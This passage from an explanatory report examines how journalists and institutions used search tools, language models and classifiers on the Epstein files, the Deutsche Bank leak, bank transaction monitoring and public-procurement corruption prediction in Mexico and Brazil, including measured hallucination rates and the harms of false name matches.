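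The Times chose a threshold that caught most duplicates but also produced many false matches. Its developers adjusted the threshold by hand based on reporters' feedback on the answers. That method is biased toward removing too much, because reporters can complain about repeated pages but not about pages they never saw. The choice was still reasonable in the first weeks, when reporters had time to read only a small part of the release and hundreds of repeated pages would have reduced that further. In a slower investigation, moving likely duplicates to the bottom of the results would be safer than removing them.

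The annotator didn't count two copies of a page as exact duplicates if their redactions differed, so Diff's measured precision fell when it matched them. Nguyen and colleagues consider such pairs the most useful for reporting because one copy can reveal what the other hides. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) describes a document that appears six times with different parts blacked out. DW, the German broadcaster, found two copies of a call to an official tip line, one redacted and the other not. A query that drops the pages Diff marked could drop the more revealing copy, so reporters would need a separate search to find these pairs.

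Such a search could also expose victims. Associated Press reporters repeatedly found names that were blacked out in one version of a document but visible in another, according to PBS's *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*. Software can find these discrepancies, but a person has to decide whether a hidden name belongs to an official or to someone Epstein abused.

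### From leads to published stories

By mid-June 2026, more than 100 journalists had asked the Engine about 4,500 questions. Roughly 60 led to targeted written reports, and at least 20 of those contributed to published stories. The subjects included the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer after her ties to Epstein came out, and Harvard figures who had sought Epstein's favour.

The Times warned users not to trust statistical claims, to treat every report as fallible, and to check findings against the cited documents and add their own reporting. Many of the questions that never became stories concerned living people and unproven allegations. Nguyen and colleagues write that the newspaper's standard worked "precisely because most leads did not survive it". The newspaper's own award entry, published by the Online Journalism Awards as *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*,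 likewise describes the output as leads, not facts.

About a third of the targeted reports therefore helped produce a story, which is a good result for a few minutes of computing. But "contributed" could mean anything from the central discovery to a minor detail. The team did not compare the Engine with reporters using only ordinary search, so nobody knows how many of the 20 stories the newspaper would have found anyway. All the evidence of the Engine's usefulness comes from the people who built it, and they don't name the language model that planned the queries, which makes it harder for outsiders to test.

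One of the most serious allegations of official misconduct came from a BBC listener who searched the files by hand. Using initials, shortened names and places as search terms, she found an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. She told the BBC, which reported it. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor in February 2026 on suspicion of misconduct in public office. The Reuters Institute, which gives this account, also interviewed George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian. He warned that AI could misinterpret context or overstate a person's connection to Epstein, and advised using it only as a starting point.

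The listener's search worked because she guessed that people might write about a prince without using his full name. A language model can try many more such guesses, but neither she nor the model can tell from a single email whether a crime took place.

### When language models invent claims

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well Diff found duplicates, but not how often the Engine's reports contained false statements. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) of Northwestern University had tested a smaller system for false statements. They ran language models on a laptop so that a newsroom could search confidential files without sending them to an outside company. The Times could use Google's cloud database because the Epstein files were already public, but a newsroom with a secret leak may not be able to do the same.

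One test used 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, including permits, legal filings and letters. A model first summarised the collection and planned five to seven lines of inquiry. It investigated each one separately and wrote a cited report on it. Another step scored the reports for relevance and coverage, and the model merged those that passed into a single briefing. The other test used 64 articles and reports on the environmental impact of AI.

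The researchers divided the reports into individual claims and checked whether the cited passages supported them. They also calculated a severity index, averaged over the reports, that gave each invented claim one point if it was minor, two if it was major and three if it was critical. A lower index is better.

| Model | Golf course: claims supported | Golf course: severity | AI and environment: claims supported | AI and environment: severity |
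|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B (Alibaba) | 98% | 1.0 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 100% | 1.5 | 92% | 22.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | could not run | could not run | 100% | 8.6 |

On the golf course documents, the two models that could run produced the equivalent of one or two minor inventions per report. GPT-OSS did far worse on AI and the environment, where its score of 22.5 was equivalent to seven or eight critical inventions per report. It often referred to documents and facts that its search had not found. Hagar and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on its training data, which probably contained a lot about AI's environmental impact and very little about Scottish building permits.

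If they are right, the Epstein files are a difficult case. Journalists and internet users had written about Epstein for years before the release, and some of what they wrote was false. A model could add a rumour from its training data to an answer about a document that doesn't mention it. Citations help only if the reporter checks that the cited page supports the claim.

Merging the reports created more errors. The system had no step for correcting mistakes, so an invented claim in one report passed into the final briefing. Qwen, the most reliable model overall, added two severe inventions and one invalid citation when it merged its golf course reports, which had contained almost no errors. An editor who read only the final briefing would have seen the least reliable version. The searches also focused on building plans and permits and missed other material that might have been useful. Checking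 the finished claims can't reveal that omission.

All three models date from 2025 and were small enough to run on a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. Much stronger models now exist, so these error rates should not be applied to current systems. The merging problem is likely to last longer because it comes partly from the design. Each time a model rewrites its own earlier summary, the summary moves further from the original documents. Reporters can reduce the risk by checking the separate reports as well as the final one.

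### The names read out in Congress

The best-documented false suspicion from the January release came from two congressmen, with no sign that a search tool was involved. On 9 February 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, spent about two hours reading unredacted files at the Justice Department and found six men's names that the department had blacked out in the public version. The department made the names visible after Massie pointed to the documents. The next day, in *Decoding Epstein Files* (Khanna, 2026), Khanna read all six names into the record of the House of Representatives. He described the men as "wealthy, powerful men" whom the department had hidden "for no apparent reason".

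Four of the six men Rep. Khanna named apparently had nothing to do with Epstein. Later that week Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, wrote that several of the six were "completely random people" whom the FBI had chosen for a lineup years earlier. CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files* concluded that Blanche probably meant four men on a list of 20 names, in a document with 20 redacted photographs. The list did not appear to include any allegations, and the Justice Department said the four appear in no other document in the release. The other two men had known dealings with Epstein, but CBS News noted that the files did not appear to implicate any of the six directly in a crime.

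Khanna did not accuse the men of specific offences, and he replied that if some of them had no connection to Epstein's crimes, that should be reported too. But he had already called all six powerful and suggested that officials were covering up for them. Blanche blamed the two congressmen for forcing the names into the open. But his own department had removed the redactions, apparently without explaining that the list was from a lineup. A brief explanation on 9 February could have prevented the mistake.

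The department had announced that it would redact material only to protect victims and their families, so redacting a man's name looked like a favour to him. Khanna and Massie drew a conclusion from the redaction before they understood the document.

Software may have played some part in the original redactions. Katie Phang (2026), who is suing the department over the files, says it has admitted using AI software to redact and withhold documents. A commentary by Legal AF (2026), *DOJ SLIPS UP and ADMITS it used Translation and AI Software*, identifies the review platform as Everlaw, which the Miami Herald also used to search the release. Neither account connects the software to the six names, which people chose to unredact and read aloud.

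Other people faced abuse merely because their names or emails appeared in the files. One academic told Reason (2026) that he had received death threats and messages from strangers accusing him of conspiring with Epstein to abuse infants. Later that month the department sent Congress a letter that mentioned more than 300 prominent people, and ABC News' *DOJ sends letter to Congress defending redactions in Epstein files* (2026) noted that their inclusion was not evidence of wrongdoing. Researchers at the University of Wollongong warn that common or partial names can also link innocent people to viral claims by coincidence.

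### Forged evidence and public search tools

AI did help produce other false accusations. Some people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to remove the black boxes from photographs in the files. A chatbot can't recover a face that isn't in the image, so Grok generated fake ones. Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat explained the problem in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026). The Times had not instructed its Engine to recover redacted text, and reporters who suspected that the Engine had done so were mistaken.

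Other users fabricated evidence with AI. PolitiFact traced an accusation of cannibalism against a television host to AI-generated audio of a supposed whistleblower. One post repeating the claim had 12.5 million views within about two days. Fake photographs showed a politician and a film director with Epstein. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reported in its *Dispatch* that Google's detection tool had identified the images as products of Google's own models. The director's name appears once in the real files, in a 2009 email about a film after-party.

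In these cases a person used a machine to fabricate evidence, and other people spread it. Chatbots were also poor at detecting the fakes. A conspiracy theorist claimed that Grok had called one of the Epstein images real, according to Digital Journal. In separate tests in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Grok, ChatGPT and two of Google's Gemini models all accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Searching the official files is a better way to check whether a supposed email is real. A search for an email that a former governor had supposedly sent to Epstein found nothing.

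Volunteers have also built public tools for searching the real documents. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes how a Reddit user in 2025 had a language model transcribe and summarise more than 33,000 pages that a House committee had released as disordered images. Jmail, which presents Epstein's emails like an ordinary inbox, reported 25 million visitors after the January release. Readers can use such tools to check a newspaper's claims, provided that the tools link to the original documents.

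Jmail's creators also made Jikipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Its entries describe people's contacts with Epstein, what they may have known about his crimes and, in some cases, which laws they might have broken, according to The Daily Star's *AI wiki turns Epstein files into encyclopedia*. Jikipedia publishes material similar to the unverified leads about living people that the Times kept inside its newsroom, and a mistake by its language model could put a false criminal accusation beside someone's name. Another tool, EpsteIn, compares a user's LinkedIn contacts with names in the files. It could easily confuse a colleague with a stranger of the same name, as TransUnion's software did with Sergio Ramirez.

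The clearest documented harm from a public tool was the exposure of victims' personal details. In February 2026, the operator of a database of 1.38 million documents from the files discovered that it contained victims' names, phone numbers and fragments of Social Security numbers. The Justice Department had failed to remove them, and the database had made them searchable for weeks. rhowardstone's *Confession*, the operator's own account, describes the attempts to fix this. The operator first used fixed patterns to find personal details in one long document. Of the 54 resulting changes, 43 were wrong, and the removed text included case numbers and Epstein's own address. The operator then tried name-recognition software, which produced thousands of false detections.

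The operator succeeded only after finding victims' names in some of the documents. A search for those exact details took 95 seconds and found more than 4,000 matches in over 400 documents. The operator removed the matches and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, check the affected documents for remaining clues. The list of known names made the search far more precise, as a tip about one ministry would in a search for corrupt contracts. The operator points out that the department had had such a list for years.

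The details remained elsewhere after they were removed from one database. A survivor sued the US government and Google in March 2026. She alleges that Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, produced content that would let anyone contact victims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. The claims now also involve xAI, the company behind Grok, and concern more than 100 survivors. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports that the Justice Department and both companies have asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the disclosure was not wilful.

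## The Deutsche Bank leak and automated bank monitoring

In November 2026 journalists began publishing stories based on 15.6 million internal documents from Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest bank. GIJN's *How a Global South-Led Reporting Collective Broke the ‘Inside Deutsche Bank’ Mega-Leak* (2026) counts 56 media outlets and more than 150 planned stories. According to the project's own account, *The Leak* (Ogunlesi, 2026), more than 230 journalists had access to the files. Unlike the Panama Papers, which came from a law firm, many of these files came from the departments that were supposed to catch suspicious clients, so reporters could see what the bank did after someone raised an alarm.

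Two whistleblowers copied the files and gave them to the Indian journalist Josy Joseph and the South African journalist Khadija Sharife. The whistleblowers also gave material to the US Department of Justice, Britain's tax authority and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' suspicious activity reports.

The project has published little about how reporters searched the files. Ogunlesi mentions only open-source software on servers in Europe. *Leak of 15 million files from Deutsche Bank exposes secrets* (Joseph, 2026) reports that the Data and Research Center (DARC), a German group, gave technical support. DARC develops OpenAleph, an offshoot of OCCRP's Aleph, and its *HelloWorld* (2025) describes OpenAleph as the basis of its services. OpenAleph is therefore the most likely tool, but this is an inference. Ogunlesi does not mention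 AI, and the project's account gives no grounds for crediting AI with the findings.

### One payment through a bank's controls

Banks in most countries must monitor their customers' payments and report any they suspect involve crime. In a hypothetical example, Anton Varga asks a bank in Limassol to send €480,000 from Larkfield Trading to Greece.

When Larkfield opened its account, the bank recorded who owned the company, what it traded in and how much money it expected to handle, say €20,000 a month. The bank also gave it a risk rating. Varga's payment is 24 times the expected monthly amount. Before the money moves, a name filter compares the sender and recipient with lists of sanctioned people and finds no match.

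A second program, called transaction monitoring, looks at the pattern of payments, often overnight. Much of it consists of fixed rules, such as one that flags any payment above ten times what the customer normally moves in a month. Banks call such a flag an alert. Some banks also use trained classifiers to score the alerts or to look for patterns the rules miss.

An analyst reads the alert and the account history, then either closes the alert with a written reason or passes it to an investigator. The investigator asks Larkfield's banker what the money was for. If Varga can produce a contract for a flat in Athens, the investigator may well close the case. If the banker can say only that Varga is a valued client, the investigator writes up the suspicion, and a senior compliance officer decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the authorities.

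The bank is not allowed to tell Varga about the report. It doesn't automatically have to close his account, and police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it. Whether to keep him as a client is a separate decision, and the managers who make it know how much he earns the bank.

Monitoring works less well when the customer belongs to another bank. Large banks act as correspondents, passing on payments for smaller banks that don't operate in the country or currency of the payment. If Larkfield's bank sent the money through a correspondent, the correspondent would see two names and an amount, but not the €20,000 estimate or the account's history.

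### What happened to the warnings

One of the most serious cases in the files concerns Jho Low, a Malaysian financier accused of playing a leading part in looting 1MDB, a state investment fund that allegedly lost more than $4.5 billion. In 2015 Deutsche Bank kept processing transfers worth millions linked to Low, after damaging press reports and after filing its own suspicious activity reports. Direkt36's *Inside Deutsche Bank* (2026), the Hungarian edition of the project's main story, adds that 1MDB is now suing the bank's Malaysian subsidiary. A bank can lawfully report a customer and keep the account, so the payments don't prove a breach without evidence of why the bank continued them.

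Deutsche Bank took on Jeffrey Epstein as a client in 2013, after he had been convicted of a sexual offence involving a minor. It later classed nearly $600 million in payments linked to him and his associates as suspicious, more than double the amount previously known to the public. *Inside Deutsche Bank* (Obermaier, Obermayer and colleagues, 2026), the Canadian edition of the same story, puts the total at more than $600 million. Some of these payments may have been lawful. The bank calculated the total afterwards, so it is limited evidence of how well the monitoring worked at the time.

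Reporters also found that Deutsche Bank had courted oligarchs and tried to expand its Russian business shortly before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, despite warnings about regulation and money laundering, according to RTL Today's *Questionable past* (2026). Christian Sewing, now the chief executive, was in the working group that developed the strategy. Several German partners saw a pattern, and Der Spiegel wrote that the bank had neglected controls to save money and avoid hindering its traders, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Durchgestochene Daten* reported.

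An earlier leak of suspicious activity reports supported the same conclusion. It covered the "mirror trades", in which customers moved money out of Russia by buying shares in Moscow for roubles while connected companies sold the same shares abroad for dollars. Deutsche Bank's staff and systems raised more than 100 internal alerts about the companies involved between 2012 and 2015, according to OCCRP's *The FinCEN Files*, so a lack of alerts does not explain why the scheme lasted.

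The new files can't show how often the bank got such decisions wrong, because they come largely from units that deal with problem clients. Even a bank that handled nearly all its alerts well would have many bad cases over 20 years. A "warning" in these stories can be an alert, a colleague's objection or a newspaper article, so the files are better evidence about managers' decisions than about software.

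### The bank's answer

Deutsche Bank replied on the day the stories appeared. In its *Stellungnahme der Deutschen Bank zu aktuellen Medienberichten* (2026), the bank says that the events happened many years ago, in some cases two decades ago, and that it reviewed the relevant ones at the time and worked closely with regulators. It also says that it has changed fundamentally since then under Sewing, who took over in 2018.

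The bank says it invested €7 billion directly in its controls between 2019 and 2025, improved how it recognises and manages risks, and changed its culture. It says this work helped it correct past weaknesses and reach important regulatory milestones, and that it is now "a different, stronger and safer bank". It told reporters that it had resolved the matter of payments linked to Rifaat al-Assad, a former vice-president of Syria, in 2022 and had disclosed this publicly. It has also said that taking on Epstein as a client was a mistake, which it regrets. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Datenleck bei der Deutschen Bank* (2026) reports that Sewing later apologised publicly and admitted errors, but insisted that the bank's course had "always been right".

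The dates support much of this defence. The bank took on Epstein, processed Low's transfers and allowed the mirror trades before Sewing became chief executive, and documents about those years can't show how its present controls perform. The defence is weaker on Russia, because the expansion plans came when the €7 billion programme was already under way, and Sewing was involved. The spending figure also doesn't show how well the controls work. The number of serious alerts that managers overrode each year would reveal more, but the bank has not given one.

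Frankfurt prosecutors are examining whether Deutsche Bank filed suspicious activity reports too late on transactions between 2013 and 2018, according to Fortune (2026). BaFin, the German financial regulator, had fined the bank $27.5 million in February 2025 for three offences. After the leak, Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil demanded "full transparency" about how the bank had fixed its failures. BaFin promised to act if the leaked files contained new, relevant information.

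### False alerts and what machine learning changes

Most of the alerts that bank staff review lead nowhere, so someone who dismisses a warning is not necessarily protecting a rich client. Software vendors often quote false-alert rates above 90%, but they have an interest in a high number, and banks don't all count false alerts the same way. A bank can easily measure the share of alerts that its staff decide to report, but they may close an alert on a real launderer or report an innocent customer.

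Suppose that a bank's rules raise 10,000 alerts a year and 500 of them end in reports. The bank then trains a classifier on past decisions and stops reviewing the half of the alerts with the lowest scores. Ten of the 500 reports were in that half. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Rules only | Rules and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Alerts that end in a report | 500 | 490 |
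| Share of alerts reported | 5% | 9.8% |
| Staff hours, at one hour per alert | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The bank saves the work of about three full-time employees and misses 2% of the reports it would otherwise have filed, which many managers would accept. But nine in ten alerts still don't result in a report. Before the change, an analyst who closed every alert unread would have matched the bank's final decision 19 times out of 20. People become careless when almost every alert is a false alarm, and the classifier reduces that problem only a little.

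The classifier in the example also can't find crimes that the rules missed, because it only sorts alerts they have already raised. To find those crimes, a bank has to run a model on all its payments, where laundering is so rare that the model raises many false alerts. The study of Rwandan mobile money therefore fixed the precision and then measured recall. That is more informative than a promise to cut false alerts, which any bank can do by switching off a rule.

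Flawed labels could also hide favouritism. If managers had regularly approved oligarchs' payments with little scrutiny, a model trained on those decisions would repeat their judgement on thousands of accounts, without anyone having to email a colleague to overrule them. Reporters could find such emails in the Deutsche Bank files, but a biased score would be much harder to recognise in a leak.

A more accurate model could not have resolved the Low case either, because the bank had already filed reports on Low when it processed the payments. Machine learning can reduce the time staff waste and may find networks of accounts that look harmless individually, but it can't make a bank give up a profitable client.

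### How useful are millions of reports?

American banks send their reports under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires them to keep records on customers and share some of them with the government. Nicholas Anthony (2026), a researcher at the Cato Institute, told Congress in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* that the system hardly works. Cato is a libertarian think tank that wants Congress to consider repealing the law. Anthony's case rests on figures from a single year, when financial institutions spent an estimated $59 billion on compliance and filed 28.7 million reports, which prompted 275 investigations.

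That would be one investigation for every 104,000 reports, at a cost of about $215 million per investigation. Neither ratio fairly measures the system, because of what the figures include.

The figure of 275 counts only investigations by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that began with a report. It excludes cases from the FBI, drug investigators and state police, who also use the reports. It also excludes cases in which investigators had a suspect from another source and searched the reports for accounts, associates and earlier suspicions, even if a report helped to convict someone.

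Most of the 28.7 million Bank Secrecy Act reports are routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, not reports of suspicious activity. A shop that deposits its cash takings can generate dozens a year. Comparing the 275 with suspicious activity reports alone would give a much higher yield, though still a low one. The $59 billion pays for the whole compliance system, including identity checks, not only for writing reports.

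IRS investigators, by contrast, have said that in a large majority of the cases they recommend for prosecution, the main suspect appears in a Bank Secrecy Act report. This measure is also unhelpful, because people who handle a lot of cash will appear in the files whether or not they commit a crime, and a match doesn't show that the report made any difference. The IRS figure therefore overstates the value of the reports about as surely as Anthony's figure understates it.

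FinCEN could settle much of the dispute by disclosing how the government uses the reports. A 2020 law requires it and other agencies to provide key statistics on this, but Anthony says FinCEN missed the first deadline and has still not complied after five years. Its acting director told Congress in 2022 that "we need to do a better job" of communicating how effective its work is. In a later dispute over cash reporting near the Mexican border, the next director, Andrea Gacki, said the reports would help investigators against "powerful illicit networks", but days later she could not tell Congress how many criminals the reports had helped catch.

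The agency's silence on this is Anthony's best argument. An agency that collects records on millions of people should be able to say what it gets from them, and a critic can reasonably use the only count available. Useful statistics would separate suspicious activity reports from routine cash reports, and cases that began with a report from cases where a report only confirmed a bank account.

Anthony also found that banks most often file reports because they are unsure where a customer's money came from or because a transaction fell below the $10,000 threshold. Terrorism accounts for 0.013% of the reports and human trafficking for 0.04%. One of these rare reports could stop an attack, but the common reasons are weak evidence of crime, as the audit of IRS cash seizures showed.

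Inflation has made the threshold cover more transactions, without any new technology. The government set it at $10,000 in 1945, equivalent to about $180,000 today, and has never raised it. The rule originally applied only to very large cash deals but now includes the sale of a used car.

### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank that has reported a customer several times may decide that keeping the account isn't worth the risk. The customer gets a letter saying the account will be closed, often without a reason. If the bank made the decision because of a suspicious activity report, the law forbids it to reveal the report. This rule makes sense, because a launderer who learned of the report could move the money and destroy records. But it also prevents an innocent customer from pointing out that the bank confused two people or misunderstood a payment.

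Suppose Varga's contract for the flat was genuine but the investigator never asked for it. Varga could have cleared up the matter in a day. Instead he loses his account and has to explain the closure to the next bank without knowing the reason for it.

Anthony's testimony includes two cases with political origins. Anna Chechovich, who works for the Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, lost her bank access in the United States after Russia put the organisation on its terrorist list. Félix Maradiaga, who had organised peaceful protests in Nicaragua, lost accounts, had assets frozen and was put on an international watch list. In both cases a government that wanted to silence an opponent supplied the information, and the banks treated it as a warning sign. Anthony chose these examples to support repeal, so they don't show how common such closures are, but they do show that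 an accurate match can harm the wrong person if the list is false.

Some banks have also left American towns near the Mexican border, where customers make many cross-border payments that are expensive to check. A bank can do this without flagging any individual customer. In *Financial Surveillance Is Expanding Before Our Eyes*, Anthony (2026) expects more closures after a 2026 presidential order that called on banks to report people they suspect of being in the country illegally.

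Banks' incentives help explain why they can drop harmless customers and keep notorious ones. A regulator can fine a bank for missing a launderer, but the bank seldom pays anything for closing an innocent person's account. If a customer brings in $100 a year, spending a few hours on an alert costs more than the account earns. The profit from a client like Epstein could pay for many reviews, and a senior banker might argue for keeping him. The leaked files include exceptions made for rich clients, but there is no similar archive for people who lost small accounts. Measuring how far banks behave this way would require comparable figures on closures and exemptions, sorted by customers' wealth.

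### Publishing files about suspicion

Deutsche Bank and its regulators would probably not have told the public how the bank handled these clients. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, regulators seldom publish the documents behind a fine, and a court case may come a decade later or never. The strongest argument for publication is that a leak can show that staff saw a problem and managers overruled them. Without the internal reports on Low, the 2015 transfers would look like an oversight.

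But a suspicious activity report records what a bank suspected, usually before anyone had heard the customer's explanation. It may name relatives, business partners and people who only received a payment, and they can't correct a report they have never seen. Publication may also make bank employees write less frankly, or reveal to a real criminal which accounts investigators know about.

Suspicion can reach a bank's client through several indirect links. One Deutsche Bank client in the main story was a company whose ultimate beneficial owner was a Saudi businessman on the "Golden Chain", a list of purported al-Qaeda sponsors found in a 2002 raid in Bosnia. The listing gave the bank good reason to ask questions, but it was not a finding that he had financed terrorism, let alone that the company had. Readers who see his name beside Epstein's could easily miss that difference.

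Reporters can limit this harm by writing mainly about the bank's conduct. To show that managers ignored an alert, a story needs the date, the amount, the warning and the decision. It needs the customer's name only if the customer held public power or readers can't understand the case without it. Stories should also make clear how far a suspicion got, since an alert that an analyst closed in ten minutes is much weaker evidence than a report that led to charges.

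The whistleblowers say they obtained the information lawfully and acted in the public interest. Ogunlesi reports that no media group paid them, but that they could receive a share of any penalties the bank pays to the US government because of their information. This gives them a reason to present the bank in a bad light, so it is fair to ask which files they left out, though the incentive doesn't make the documents false.

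The project has decided not to put the raw data online, unlike ICIJ, which published the names of people behind offshore companies in a searchable database. Withholding the data protects customers whom the bank merely suspected, but it also prevents readers from checking a story against the full file. As a compromise, the project lets other journalists and researchers apply to DARC for access. Anyone admitted could catch a reporter's mistake, but could also read about customers who have never done anything to justify a story.

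## Predicting corruption from public contracts and budgets

Public procurement, the purchase of goods and services by governments, accounts for about 12% of the world's economic output, according to *Public procurement cartels* (Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues, 2025). Many governments publish their contracts, so the main difficulty is deciding which of several million to inspect.

Auditors have long relied on red flags, which are measurable features of a contract associated with corruption, such as a single bidder or a deadline too short for outsiders to meet. Fixed rules are enough to count these. A trained classifier can combine many more features, but it usually has to learn from data on people the authorities have already caught, as Brazil's MARA project did.

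### Learning from sanctioned firms in Mexico

Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas (2025), in *Learning from sanctioned government suppliers*, studied 2.3 million contracts that Mexican public bodies paid for with federal money between 2011 and 2022. Nearly 260,000 private suppliers held these contracts. The researchers took their examples of wrongdoing from two official blacklists, one kept by the tax authority and one by the ministry of public administration. The tax authority's list covers companies that issued invoices for transactions that never took place. The other covers suppliers punished by the ministry for misconduct in public contracting. Of the 14,535 companies on the lists, 1,673 had contracts in the data.

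The lists don't show which contracts were corrupt, so the researchers labelled every contract of a listed company as fraudulent, whatever its date. They had checked that a company's contracts were similar from year to year and changed little after a sanction, although only 283 of the companies had any contracts after being sanctioned. The label covered between 2.2% and 5% of each year's contracts, probably including some honest ones. Some companies have gone to court to get off the procurement blacklist. Because the researchers combined three editions of that list, the contracts of a company that later cleared its name may still be labelled fraudulent.

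The other 258,000 suppliers are a bigger problem because many are honest, but some are corrupt and have not been caught. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both honest and corrupt firms. If it is trained to treat every unsanctioned firm as honest, it learns to clear firms that resemble the uncaught ones. Testing becomes unreliable too, because a correct flag on an uncaught firm counts as a false alarm.

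Positive-unlabelled learning treats the sanctioned firms as known cases and all other firms as an unknown mixture. The version that worked best in Mexico was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts contracts through a series of tests on their characteristics. Every tree trains on all the known cases in the training data and a random draw of the unlabelled ones. The researchers also have to set the share of all contracts assumed to be fraudulent. They used 5% because the model performed best at that value, so the figure is not an estimate of Mexican corruption.

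### A small example of the method

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 contracts belong to sanctioned firms, and that an analyst assumes 100 are fraudulent in all. That leaves 60 hidden cases among the other 960 contracts. The analyst knows whether each supplier belongs to the core of the contracting network, its most densely connected part. Of the 40 known cases, 30 have a supplier in the core. If the hidden cases resemble the known ones, 75% of them, or 45, do too. (All these figures are invented.)

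| | Supplier in the core | Supplier outside the core |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 230 | 770 |
| Known cases | 30 | 10 |
| Fraud rate if all other contracts are honest | 13% | 1.3% |
| Estimated hidden cases | 45 | 15 |
| Fraud rate including hidden cases | 33% | 3.2% |

The correction multiplies both rates by 2.5, so it doesn't change which group looks riskier. It does affect how the trees choose their questions. A tree compares p, the share of fraudulent contracts that have a feature, with q, the share of honest contracts that have it. The Mexican model measures the gap with the Hellinger distance:

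d = √[(√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))²].

In the example, p is 75%. Once the analyst removes the 45 hidden cases, 155 of the 900 presumably honest contracts are in the core, so q is 17% and d is about 0.61. A short deadline that occurs in 60% of fraudulent contracts and 49% of honest ones would have a d of only 0.11, so the tree splits on core membership first. Because the formula compares shares rather than counts, it still works when fraud is rare.

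The method assumes that the hidden cases resemble the known ones. Medina-Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rarely holds and is a problem in their own data. If inspectors seldom look outside the core, and only 15 of the 60 hidden cases are inside it, then 55 of the 770 contracts outside the core are fraudulent, or 7%, more than twice the model's estimate.

### What the Mexican model could and couldn't find

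The model used 60 features. Forty describe the contracts, buyers and suppliers, including the price, the time allowed for bids and the share of a supplier's contracts awarded without competition. One of these forty tests whether a public body's contract prices follow Benford's law, a pattern found in the digits of many genuine sets of figures but often missing from invented ones. The other 20 features describe a network that links each public body to every supplier it has hired, including how close a supplier is to the network's core and how well connected its neighbours are.

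The researchers never put contracts from the same company in both the training and the test data. They also limited the number of training contracts from each of the largest suppliers. The top 5% of suppliers held nearly 64% of all contracts, so the model might otherwise have learned to recognise big companies instead of fraud.

They then ranked the test contracts by risk and counted the known cases from the top down. Averaged over every possible stopping point, the model's list contained 2.3 times as many known cases as a random list would. The Corruption Risk Index, an average of fixed red-flag indicators that Fazekas helped devise, scored 0.63 on the same measure, which is worse than chance. When the researchers trained the model on the early years of two presidencies and tested it on a later year of each, it scored 2.31 and 1.81.

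None of these figures measures precision, the share of flagged contracts that are actually corrupt. The average includes lists far longer than any audit office could work through, and a highly ranked contract may be corrupt even if its supplier has never been punished. Nobody knows how many of the model's 1,000 highest-ranked contracts an auditor would find to be corrupt.

Seven of the ten most influential features came from the network. The model gave higher scores to suppliers near the core of the network and to those that shared many buyers with other suppliers. The researchers suggest that such firms may be coordinating to win contracts. But an honest medicine wholesaler that sells to every hospital would have a similar position.

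The model was seriously flawed in how it scored contracts awarded directly, without competition. Direct awards are a well-known warning sign of corruption and make up about 75% of the contracts. Among suppliers that got fewer than half their contracts this way, a higher share of direct awards raised the risk score. Above 90%, the relationship reversed, and the model scored suppliers with almost only direct awards as low-risk. The researchers attribute this to the long paper trail an open tender leaves, from which auditors can build a case, while a direct award leaves little to audit. The model had partly learned where inspectors look, so an official could lower a favoured supplier's score by holding no tenders.

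Past enforcement may also explain why the Corruption Risk Index did so badly. Its indicators are meant to detect favouritism by powerful officials. These officials can keep the paperwork legal, and their suppliers may never appear on a blacklist. The index could therefore detect corruption that the labels leave out, but a test against those labels can't show whether it does. Medina-Hernández and colleagues recommend using the index and the trained model together.

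### Brazil's random audits

Brazil has better training data than Mexico because it has chosen municipalities for audit by lottery since 2003, exempting only cities with more than 500,000 people. Teams of 10 to 15 federal auditors usually spend a couple of weeks in each chosen municipality examining how it used federal money. Municipalities with no recorded violations have therefore been checked, whereas Mexico's unsanctioned firms were not necessarily investigated.

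Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, used municipal budgets to predict the audit results. They trained a gradient boosting classifier on up to 797 accounting items, such as farm spending and property tax. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers counted a municipality as corrupt if auditors had found severe irregularities such as fraud, favouritism or inflated invoices, as they had in 42% of first audits. Including mismanagement would have raised the share to 76%.

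The model classified 72% of cases correctly, compared with 58% for always guessing "not corrupt". Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.56, so it missed 44% of the corrupt cases. In a simulation, Ash and colleagues replaced about 200 random audits a year with audits of the highest-scoring municipalities. The share of audits that found corruption rose from 47% to 86%. Mayors from some parties would have been audited more often than those from others, but equalising audit rates across the five largest parties reduced the share only to 84%.

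In the main accuracy test, different years from the same municipality could appear in both the training and test data. When Ash and colleagues held out whole municipalities, accuracy fell to 62.5%, less than five percentage points better than guessing. The 2021 version of the study reports nearly the same gain from targeted audits under this stricter split, which is possible if most errors are in the middle of the ranking. But the lotteries in the study had reached only about a quarter of Brazil's municipalities, so the lower accuracy is a better guide to how the model would perform in the rest.

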